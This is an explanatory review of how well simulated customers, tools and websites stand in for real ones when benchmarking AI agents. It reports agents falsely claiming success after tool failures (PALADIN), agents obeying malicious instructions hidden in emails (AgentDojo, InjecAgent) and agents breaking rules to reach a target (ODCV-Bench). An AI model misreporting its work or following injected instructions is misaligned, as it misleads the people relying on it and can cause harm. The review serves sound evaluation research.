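In both studies, the simulator overstated the agent's success on average. Zhou and colleagues report that simulators mostly err in this direction, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. Understatements were concentrated in the hardest tasks, where the design makes them likely. The sizes of the errors are not comparable, because one study tested GPT-5.2 on all 165 tasks and the other tested the older GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks.

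Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns and words per turn for simulated and human customers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found far more very short messages from people. Both can be true if people mix two-word replies with longer explanations, because an average doesn't show that variation. An agent that misreads two-word replies would then fail with these people but not with a simulator whose messages are all close to the average length.

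Neither study supports a fixed correction, such as subtracting 10 points from every simulated result, because the right correction would depend on the simulator, the tasks and the customers, and might depend on the agent. Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulators rank different agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators hardly changed, but they recruited no people for that comparison.

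### People's verdicts against τ-bench's score

After each conversation, the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Across all 495 conversations, these percentages imply that people judged about 68% to be successes, only 5 points above the rate from the automatic score. Comparing those two averages would miss almost all of the disagreement, because the human judgment and the automatic score differed in almost half of the conversations. People were even slightly more likely to report success when the score was 0 (70.6%) than when it was 1 (67%).

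The 33% may include correct refusals. One survey answer was that the agent had failed because of a policy issue, "which the agent clearly explained", and 81% of the conversations with this answer scored 1. An agent that rightly refuses a refund can therefore pass the automatic test without doing what the customer wanted. This problem does not affect participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again, which were almost the same whether the score was 0 or 1.

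The 70.6% likely has a different cause, which is that participants don't always follow their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. A participant who forgets half of the instruction, or settles for something else, may be satisfied even though the database doesn't match the expected one, so the agent may have served that customer well and still scored 0.

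Replacing the simulator with a person also changed how well the scorer worked. Some of the drop from 77.8% to 63.6% may have come from participants leaving the script rather than from the agent serving them badly. To separate the two, someone would have to read the failed conversations and decide what each participant had asked for.

A language model cannot easily replace these human judges. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its ratings were slightly stricter than people's on task completion, but it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and overall performance by 18%.

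τ-bench's scoring has another weakness, which has nothing to do with the customer. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. This is possible when the correct final database is the same as the original one, as in a task where the agent should refuse. Caban also points out that a single fixed rule has no second rater, so nobody can calculate how reliable it is from agreement between raters.

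### Software tests against the people who maintain the software

The comparison is better defined in programming, because every project has people with the authority to accept or reject a change. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the scorer then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

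METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, first compared automatic scores with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the software projects' own tests on 38% of 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's submissions and found none ready to merge into a project's main code. Typical faults included missing tests, poor documentation and code that was hard to maintain.

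METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) has the latest figures. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) for 95 problems, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

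Even after this adjustment, maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic ones, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were for changes that passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

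METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person takes to do them.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
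| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The best model is the same in both columns, but the three in the middle are in reverse order. GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than the Anthropic models'. The individual horizons are imprecise because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. Still, replacing the scorer can apparently change the ranking of agents as well as their scores.

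Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write a pull request's tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but correct solution. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that this benchmark's tests wrongly accepted solutions more often than they wrongly rejected them. In τ-bench, people often disagreed with both passing and failing scores.

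METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The review was also somewhat artificial because the maintainers judged old problems and could not run the usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's *Notes* listed no repeat with newer models by mid-November 2026, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

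Review also seems to matter in real use. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms and found that after coding agents came into use, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. They did not compare test results with reviewers' decisions, but their finding shows that a score based only on tests leaves out the work of reviewing and revising code.

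### How far paid participants can stand in for customers

The participants in both τ-bench studies were playing a role, with no money at stake and no real lost parcel to be angry about. Real customers may be less patient, which would make them harder for the agent to serve. But participants can misread the instructions describing what they want, and real customers have no such instructions to misread, which would make them easier to serve. The net effect is unknown. Replaying real messages from a live service would avoid the role-playing.

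Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which participants seemed careless. In a check on 51 conversations, 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted were good, but it also rejected six good ones. The filter may have made the human sample more cooperative than real customers are if it removed genuine but unhelpful behaviour that looked like carelessness.

The known errors in τ-bench's tasks are a smaller problem for the comparison than for the scores, because people and simulators faced the same tasks and a wrong expected answer affected both. Such an error could still change the size of the difference, for example if the simulators' tidy requests led to the wrong expected answer more often.

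More basically, a customer's satisfaction doesn't show that the agent made the correct decision. Customers will probably report success if they receive a refund against the shop's policy, and may not if the agent rightly refuses them. The shop would do better to ask customers about the experience and have employees who know the policy judge the decision. METR's maintainers are more like these employees than like customers, because they decide what enters the project.

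### A smaller human sample to check the ranking

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The team should report whether the ranking of the agents and its other main conclusions stay the same. Agreement among several simulators is useful but can't replace this check, since the simulators may all differ from people in the same ways. Seshadri and colleagues found an 11-point difference between dialects that a sample of only one customer group could have missed, which is a reason to recruit from every large group.

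The sample can't be very small if the agents have similar success rates. If one agent would succeed with 70% of people and the other with 60%, a team would need roughly 350 independent conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is not far below the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected for one agent. Using the same tasks for both agents reduces the number somewhat. With 50 conversations per agent, a team could find out that the simulated results for an agent are badly wrong, but not which of two similar agents is better.

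People can also use the same sample to check the scorer by reviewing some of the passes and some of the failures. Reviewing only the passes would have found the 33% in Zhou and colleagues' data but missed the 70.6%.

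## Checks of simulated tools against real ones

The τ-bench studies replaced the customer and the judge with people but kept the shop's simulated tools. Other researchers have checked simulated tools directly, mostly one call at a time.

### What a tool does during one call

When an agent calls a refund tool, the tool first checks the arguments, the values the agent filled in. Some arguments break the interface's written rules, for example by leaving out the order number, while others follow the rules but make no sense, such as a refund of $540.40 for a bottle that cost $54.04. The tool also looks up the order's current state, because a customer can't return an order that hasn't arrived.

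If the request is valid, the tool updates the state. A single refund may change the order's status, the list of returned items, a gift card's balance and the payment log, and later calls can depend on any of these. The tool then sends a response in a fixed format. The agent may need to copy an identifier from the response into its next call, or use an error code to decide what to do.

Real tools also fail for reasons unrelated to the request. A response can arrive late, break off partway or contain only the first 20 of 60 orders. Timeouts are especially hard to simulate because they can occur before or after a refund has gone through. Whoever builds the simulator has to choose which of these happened and store the matching state.

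### How one missed update spoils a task

Suppose the customer wants the $54.04 refunded to a gift card that has $10 on it, and then to buy a $40 lunchbox with the card. The language model emulating the tools confirms the refund but doesn't add the money to the card.

| Agent's call | Real shop | Emulated shop |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order and card | Order delivered, card holds $10.00 | Same |
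| Refund the bottle to the card | "Refund issued", card holds $64.04 | "Refund issued", card still holds $10.00 |
| Buy the lunchbox with the card | Order placed, card holds $24.04 | Rejected because the balance is too low |

The agent does everything correctly but fails the test, so the failure is a false alarm. It had no way to notice the problem after the refund because the simulated shop's response was the same as the real shop's. It may also make things worse by repeating the refund.

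A missed update can cause false confidence too. If the emulator failed to subtract the $40, the agent could buy a second lunchbox with money it had already spent. The test would then never show how the agent handles a refused payment.

### Correct responses with the wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make such mistakes, using 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the complete state before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the response and every change to the state. Predictions counted as correct only if they exactly matched the results of running the code.

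The tests covered seven models without extended reasoning, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5. GLM-5 gave the most accurate responses overall.

| Changes to the state | Correct state, range over seven models | Correct state, GLM-5 | Correct response, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 100% | 77% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 24% | 92% |
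| 3 | 24–36% | 28% | 90% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 22% | 86% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 2% | 90% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 4% | 60% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 28% | 70% |

Accuracy partly recovers in the last row because many of the largest updates repeat one simple change. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar makes ten changes, but this is easier for the model than five unrelated changes because it only has to continue a pattern.

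The models often gave a correct response but got the state wrong, as in the gift-card example. On calls with three or more changes, the response was correct for 50–64% of the wrong states in four of the seven models. Conversely, when a call should have failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always correctly left the state unchanged but matched the expected response only 15% of the time, mainly because it left out the structure around the error message. Testers can catch the missing structure with a simple format check, but a wrong state is much harder to spot when the response is correct.

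Exact matching makes some of these results look worse than they are. In one case, a login tool checks a one-time code and updates five fields, including the time of the check. The tool reads the time from the clock, so no model could have predicted it, and all seven models failed the case. A wrong time wouldn't matter in a test that never uses it again, but it would if the login expired after ten minutes. The models also made avoidable errors. Only Qwen3.5 got the other four fields right, and GPT-5.4 predicted no changes.

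In other respects the benchmark was easier than ordinary emulation, where the model rarely has the source code and must keep track of the state on its own. Each case started from the correct state, so mistakes couldn't accumulate. If GLM-5's 64% accuracy on single changes applied independently to each of four calls in a row, the model would get all four updates right about 17% of the time.

The overall scores don't predict how accurate an emulator would be in a typical test, because the researchers designed half of the cases to involve three to six changes. Many real calls only read data, which the models handled almost perfectly. The best of the seven models got the state right in 42% of cases. A small model that the researchers trained for this job reached 45%, but it also got only 2% right at five changes.

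### Building a simulator from real calls

Coded rules update a simulated tool's state more reliably than a language model that works it out at each call, but whoever writes them has to know how the state should change. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, tried to learn these rules from the real tools. They wanted to test agents on personal applications such as Instagram and Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. Outside researchers can't easily repeat tests on these services because the tools need personal accounts and private data.

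The team set up test accounts and recorded how the real tools responded. People wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to provoke errors, for example by removing a required value or exceeding a limit. A model then used these records to write a Python program imitating each tool. These programs are mocks by the definition used here, even though a model wrote them.

The team checked the result with 50 real calls to 14 Lark tools. Half the calls had succeeded and half had failed. The team restored the state from before each call and compared two simulators, one that used only the tools' documentation and one that also used the recorded behaviour.

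| Simulator | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Agreement with Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| With recorded behaviour | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

With documentation alone, the simulator did barely better than chance. It rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because of restrictions that didn't exist, so an agent tested on it would get many false errors. It also returned generic error messages where Lark has specific codes, so it would be a poor test of whether an agent can recover from an error.

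The 94% is encouraging, but with only 50 calls the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The check covered whether a call succeeded and how similar the response was, but not whether the simulator stored the right state afterwards, which was the main weakness found in EnvSimBench. As in that benchmark, every call started from the correct state. A simulator may also do better on calls that resemble the ones it was built from, so a team copying this method should keep some real calls out of the building process and use them for the check.

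### Argument checks and verdicts on whole attempts

In *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries out a plan on simulated tools and revises it based on the feedback before calling the real tools.

Gecko checks arguments in two stages. Fixed rules catch errors of form, such as a missing value or the wrong data type. A language model then looks for errors of meaning, such as entering "Apple Inc." where a stock-price tool expects the ticker symbol "AAPL". The checks accepted every correct call and caught every error of form, along with 63–71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model. They accepted the remaining errors, so an agent could pass with a call that the real tool would refuse.

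Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model judge could still tell successful attempts from failed ones when using Gecko's simulated tools. They took GPT-4o's attempts at multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and labelled them with the benchmark's official scorer. The judge then assessed the same attempts twice, once with the benchmark's tools and once with Gecko's. This test is indirect, and there is no direct measurement of Gecko's responses and state.

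The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with the benchmark's tools and 91.3% with Gecko's simulated tools. It missed 12.5% of the failures with either set of tools. The simulation therefore led the judge to mark about 5 percentage points more of the successes as failures, but did not lead it to miss a larger share of the failures.

This comes close to a swap experiment, but the agent's calls were fixed in advance, so the agent couldn't react to a misleading response. In the lunchbox example, much of the harm from a wrong state comes from how the agent reacts to it. The benchmark tools that the paper calls "real" are also coded mocks. EnvSimBench likewise compares models with code from synthetic environments. Of these three checks, only the one on Lark used a live commercial service.

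Imperfect simulated tools can still be useful for rehearsal. GPT-4o's score on the leaderboard rose from 76.9% to 84.6% when it first practised in Gecko, a simulated tool environment. Gecko's feedback helped it choose better calls, but this doesn't show that its score inside Gecko would predict its score elsewhere.

In an earlier check of ToolEmu, the 2024 system in which GPT-4 emulated the tools, human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks, according to Li, Fung and colleagues. That was a good result at the time for a team looking for problems to investigate. The other 31.2% is the share of reported failures that reviewers rejected, although Li, Fung and colleagues call it a false positive rate. It doesn't measure how often ToolEmu reported a failure in a safe run, or how many real failures it missed. Both percentages also depend on GPT-4 as the emulator, so they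 are mostly of historical interest.

### Which disturbance lowers success most

In AgentRobustBench, misleading information about a tool's speed or price lowered success by about 40 points, the most of any disturbance. Failed calls lowered it by about 30 points.

Liu and colleagues also write in their paper on the sim-to-real gap that "reward" conditions do the most damage. They cite *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), but its main experiments test how well agents recover from tool failures and do not compare failures with misleading prices or names. Experimental support for the claim comes instead from AgentRobustBench, which shares two authors with Liu and colleagues' paper.

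That study doesn't isolate the effect of price information, because the request, the list of tools and their wording all changed together. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request, such as one asking for the cheapest tool, and added a near-copy of the correct tool to the list. The copy's name might suggest that it was cheap or fast even though its description gave a higher cost, and the models tended to rely on the name. Success fell furthest when the researchers also abbreviated the correct tool's name.

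The 40-point figure is also imprecise because the researchers compared success on the 148 tasks that had a version with misleading prices or speeds against a baseline from all 199 tasks. Misleading information was still the most harmful disturbance for 18 of the 21 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model, the losses were closer, at 33 points for misleading information and 28 for failed calls.

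The failed calls included timeouts, rate limits, rejected credentials and unreadable responses. The type of error mattered less than which model was being tested. The scorer gave full marks only to an agent that made a correct call on its next turn, which isn't always the right reaction. If the service has rejected the agent's credentials, the same call will probably fail again, and repeating a refund that timed out can pay the customer twice. One small model had 808 failures of this kind, and in 47% of them it made no second call, often suggesting that the user try later, which some shops would prefer.

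The experiment also left out more deceptive failures. The error message replaced the tool's result, so the agent never had to handle a refund that had gone through despite a timeout. An "unreadable response" was a message saying the system couldn't read the response, so the agent never received a list that looked complete but was missing half the orders.

The largest of these effects is one of the easiest to deal with, because the test builder only has to copy the live system's full list of tools, including confusing names and outdated descriptions. Reproducing failures takes more work, because the builder has to know how often each one happens and what state it leaves behind.

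### Safety benchmarks with different environments

If simulated tools hide dangerous behaviour, agents should look less safe in more realistic environments. Li, Fung and colleagues report this pattern in their survey of 40 agent-safety benchmarks. OpenAgentSafety, which runs real software in isolated containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of tasks even though the requests were harmless. The corresponding figure from ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, was 23.9%.

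This comparison is weak evidence about realism. ToolEmu's 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent it tested, and OpenAgentSafety's 50–86% covers only tasks it classed as vulnerable to safety problems. The two benchmarks also used different models and tasks. Few other comparisons are possible because the survey classes only one of the 40 benchmarks as emulated and one as live, with 34 sandboxed and four containerised.

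Greater realism could also make an agent look safer. An agent that can't operate real software may fail to carry out a harmful instruction that it would have completed with simple simulated tools. The paper on WASP, a web-agent benchmark, calls this "security by incompetence".

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the safety rankings agreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. If $m$ benchmarks rank $n$ models without ties, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks, then

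$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

*W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank total. For unrelated rankings, *W* averages $1/m$ for $m$ benchmarks, or 0.25 for four. The observed value was 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, so unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time.

Some models ranked very differently on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm, with an unsafe score of 0.74, but the safest on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm, but every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

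These benchmarks test different things, so their rankings could disagree even if all four environments were equally realistic. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data the agent reads, and ODCV-Bench gives the agent a target it can reach by breaking rules. A model may refuse harmful requests from users and still obey instructions hidden in an email. Scoring also ranges from fixed checks of single actions to model judges that assess a pattern of behaviour.

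InjecAgent and AgentDojo are the most similar pair, and the survey classes AgentDojo's environment as more realistic. The three models that failed to resist any attack in AgentDojo resisted every attack in InjecAgent. But the two benchmarks used different attacks and tasks, and InjecAgent's scores barely differed between models. Ten of the 11 models used to calculate *W* had an attack rate of zero, and the other had 2%. A clear test of realism would use the same attacks, tasks and scorer with two versions of the tools.

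### When mocks are the better choice

Some questions are easier to answer with mocked tools, such as whether a change to an agent's instructions helped. A mock can give exactly the same responses in the runs before and after the change, which is useful because a live service's data may change between them.

Mocks can also produce rare errors on demand. If a refund tool fails once in 500 calls, a team would need about 50,000 live calls to observe 100 failures, but only 100 runs with a mock. In PALADIN, Vuddanti and colleagues injected errors into tools simulated by GPT-5 to see how agents respond when a tool fails. Before any extra training, four models falsely reported success after 40–82% of the failures. A test in which every tool worked would have missed this problem. GPT-5 also graded the agents, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

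A mock also protects people outside the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong call to a real tool can publish private content, send an email or place an order that is hard to undo. A security team trying to make an agent send money to a stranger therefore has good reason to simulate payments first. If the attack works, the team can check, without sending any money, whether the live tool would accept the same arguments from the same state.

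Providers change their tools, so even a mock built from real calls goes out of date. The team can periodically repeat a sample of read-only calls on the live service and compare the responses with the mock's. These calls are safe to repeat, but they can't show whether the mock updates its state correctly. To check that, the team needs a test account where it can make a change and then read back every record the change should have affected.

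## Copied websites, live websites and real software with invented data

Working software updates its own records, so it avoids the wrong states that a language model can produce when it emulates a tool. Testers who want an agent to use such software have three main options. They can host copies of websites on their own computers, send the agent to live websites, or fill real applications with invented accounts and records.

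Web agents, which work through a browser, are commonly tested on copied or live websites. The agent receives each page as text, a screenshot or both, and responds by clicking or typing. A copied site stays the same until the tester changes it, and the tester can reset it after every run. A live site has its real layout, content and defences against automated visitors, but its owner can change any of these between runs.

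### Similar chores on copied and real sites

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison between copied and live websites. It has 532 tedious tasks on four copied sites from WebArena, an older test of web agents: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share projects. In one task, the agent has to add up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. The researchers also wrote 70 chores for live websites and tested three models on them.

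| Model | Copied sites (532 tasks) | Real sites (70 tasks) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |

The three models rank in the same order on the copied and real sites, so a developer choosing between GPT-4o and either of the others could have relied on the copies. The order of the top two is less certain, because GPT-5 solved 22 tasks on the real sites and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rankings of three models would also match one time in six if scores on the copies were unrelated to scores on the real sites.

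The two stronger models' success rates were about a third lower on the real sites. GPT-5's 17-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A developer who took 48.3% as a forecast for these real chores would have been far too optimistic. Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't fix such forecasts, because GPT-4o, whose success rate was already very low, scored slightly higher on the real sites.

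However, the tasks on the copied and real sites were different, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of copying a website. The tasks on the real sites may have been harder. Eight students solved 50.2% of a sample of the tasks on the copies, and comparing this with a human score on the real sites would help to settle the question. On the copies, the agents also received written tips about each site, such as where to find past orders. Miyai and colleagues add that many real sites blocked the agents and that changing content made the answers hard to verify. Both problems can lower a score even if the agent works just as well.

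A better-matched test would give the agent the same task, with the same instructions, on the copied forum and on a live one. A person would work out the correct answer for the live page immediately after each run. The kind of task and the scoring would then match, although the posts would still differ.

### Why scores fell on Online-Mind2Web

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (April 2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They tested six agents and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while the other four managed 28–31%. Developers had reported much higher scores on an older benchmark, WebVoyager, including 87% for Operator and 89% for Browser Use, an open-source agent that scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web.

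These drops don't show what happens when agents move from copied sites to the live web, because WebVoyager also uses live sites. A result from Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, helps separate the causes of Operator's drop. They kept WebVoyager's 15 site categories but rewrote unclear tasks, replaced easy ones and counted a task as failed if the agent completed it on a different site. People scored the results.

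| Test of Operator | Live sites | Success |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, as reported by OpenAI | 15 | 87% |
| Emergence WebVoyager | The same 15 categories | 68.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 | 61.3% |

Operator lost about 18 of the 26 points while still on the original kinds of site. The choice of tasks, the rules and the scoring probably explain most of this loss, although Operator and the websites may also have changed between the tests. The 18 points can't be divided among these causes because the number of tasks OpenAI removed and its scoring method are unknown. The remaining 7 points were lost when both the sites and the tasks changed, and their margin of error is also about 7 points.

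Xue and colleagues also built a simple agent that only writes a Google query, opens one result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. Both sets use live sites, so the 29-point difference comes mainly from the tasks. The six main agents couldn't use this shortcut on Online-Mind2Web, because the researchers started them on a particular site and told them not to use Google Search.

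Browser Use's 89% on WebVoyager shows how leaving out tasks and checking only some of the results can raise a score. Its developers removed 55 of the benchmark's 643 tasks as impossible. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been 81%. They also had people recheck the runs that the automatic scorer had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had marked as successful, so the recheck could correct missed successes but not failures counted as successes.

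By April 2026, the best scores on Online-Mind2Web had risen above 90%. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that sells browser services, lists Browser Use's newer agent at 97.0%, GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%. The developers used different judges, so their order means little. Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Human judges scored Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5 (61.0% against 55.0%), while Xue and colleagues' automatic judge scored Claude 4.5 higher (59.3% against 47.7%).

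Tests on live websites can be easier than tests on copies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scores 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena that uses copied sites. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, and these differences evidently outweigh any advantage of copied sites.

### Changing pages and blocked agents

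The main objection to live sites is that nobody can repeat the test exactly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection on which they based much of their own benchmark, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recorded solution. They promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, but scores from before and after a replacement will cover different tasks.

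Small repairs can also change how hard a task is. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed, so testers have to choose new ones. Booking a hotel for a date far in the future can take many more clicks through a calendar than booking one for next week, so Akkil and colleagues set the dates a fixed number of days after the test. They also recommend running every test from the United States, because ESPN's menus vary by country and European visitors often have to deal with a cookie banner first.

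Some sites try to keep automated visitors out, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Some developers count a blocked agent as a failure, and many don't say what they do. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the CAPTCHA and allow another attempt after an outage. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes agents that planned a task correctly but failed because a website had shut down or a tool couldn't read a video.

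Excluding such failures makes sense when comparing agents, since a website's outage isn't evidence of which agent is better. But the result then applies only to visits where the site works and lets the agent in. If sites turned away a tenth of a customer's requests at random, Operator's 68.6% success rate would fall to about 62%. Anyone forecasting success in real use should count blocked visits as failures, while a developer comparing two versions of an agent should record them separately.

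The choice of sites also affects the score. Operator succeeded at every task on Apple's site but at only 35% of those on Booking.com, so a benchmark with more travel sites would have given it a lower average.

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured the effect of redesigns while keeping the tasks and data the same. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different periods of web design. An early version might have its search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern one might show pop-up advertisements. The table shows the results for two small open models that worked from screenshots with labels on the page elements they could interact with.

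| Interface version | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| 5 (modern) | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| 6 (minimal) | 21.0% | 14.5% |

Gemma was ahead on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the other three, so a redesign alone could change which agent a buyer would choose. Qwen's scores varied by 19 points with labelled screenshots but by only about 8 when it read the pages as text. People succeeded in 97.1% of tasks on every version. These models are far weaker than the leading agents, which may handle a redesign better. Real sites also rarely change as much at once as the web did over several decades.

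*TimeWarp* supports the case against live sites, because a score can change with the page even if the agent stays the same. It also points to a problem with copies, which usually preserve only one design. An agent trained on that design may depend on it. After Ishmam and Marino trained another small model on the oldest version, it completed 23.0% of tasks on that version but only 9.7% on version 5. A team that hosts its own copies could use several designs and report the lowest score as well as the average.

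Copied websites also need maintenance. Search on WebArena's map site stopped showing results in April 2025, and Miyai and colleagues left the site out of their benchmark partly because of this. They also found faulty answers or scoring in about a fifth of the WebArena tasks they considered, which limits how high even a perfect agent could score. They couldn't test Operator because it failed to make a secure connection to the copied sites.

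One compromise is to use live sites but block the agent's last step. Steel.dev's *ClawBench* (2026) has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases and job applications. A program intercepts the final submission, so the agent uses the real pages without buying anything. The best of the first seven models tested completed 33.3% of the tasks. This avoids most of the harm, but it can't show what the agent would do if the site rejected a submitted order. The test also isn't repeatable, because the pages can still change.

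### Real applications filled with invented records

A tester can avoid much of this drift by choosing the software and creating the records. The Tool Decathlon (Toolathlon) has 108 tasks, which use 32 applications through 604 tools. Some applications, including Google Sheets, Google Calendar and the note-taking service Notion, run on their providers' servers. For email, online courses and the web shop, Li, Zhao and colleagues installed open-source software on their own machines.

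In one task, the agent marks students' homework. It searches an inbox for the submissions, downloads and runs each program, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course-management system. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. The software is real, but the students and their emails are invented. A script then checks the grades. Preparing one task like this took a graduate student four to six hours, not including several rounds of checking afterward.

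A few tasks use information that changes, such as train times or NVIDIA's largest shareholders. For these, the scoring script looks up the current answer during the test instead of using a stored one. Live-site benchmarks could do the same where a program can reliably find the answer, but this would be difficult for a task such as choosing a suitable hotel.

The best model in the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks in October 2025. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 54.6%, according to OpenAI's results, reproduced in logdew's *GPT-5.4* (2026). The tests didn't include anybody's own inbox or calendar, so neither figure measures how often an agent would succeed in one.

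The main uncertainty is whether the invented records are difficult in the same ways as real ones, because the test, like a hand-coded mock, contains only the problems its designers thought of. Li, Zhao and colleagues deliberately included repeated homework submissions, but a real teacher might also receive a file from a student's private address or a photograph of the code.

### Experiments that change only the data

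Few experiments keep the software and the tasks the same while making the records fuller or messier. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared runs with and without very long tool responses, such as a listing of an entire database, and most models succeeded less often in the runs with them. But those runs often involved different tasks, so the length may not have caused all of the difference.

*Claw-Anything* (2026) varies the data more directly. It tests personal assistants on simulated services filled with months of a fictional user's emails, appointments and other activity. The average task has about 192,000 words of records, compared with 5,300 in an earlier benchmark of the same kind. Success fell when the researchers added more irrelevant events, simulated a longer history or introduced more contradictions between services. The contradictions also made the task harder, because the agent had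 to decide which record to believe. The irrelevant events are a better test of clutter, because the researchers designed them not to interfere with the task. Since the services were simulated, the experiment can't show how the same clutter would affect an agent in real software.

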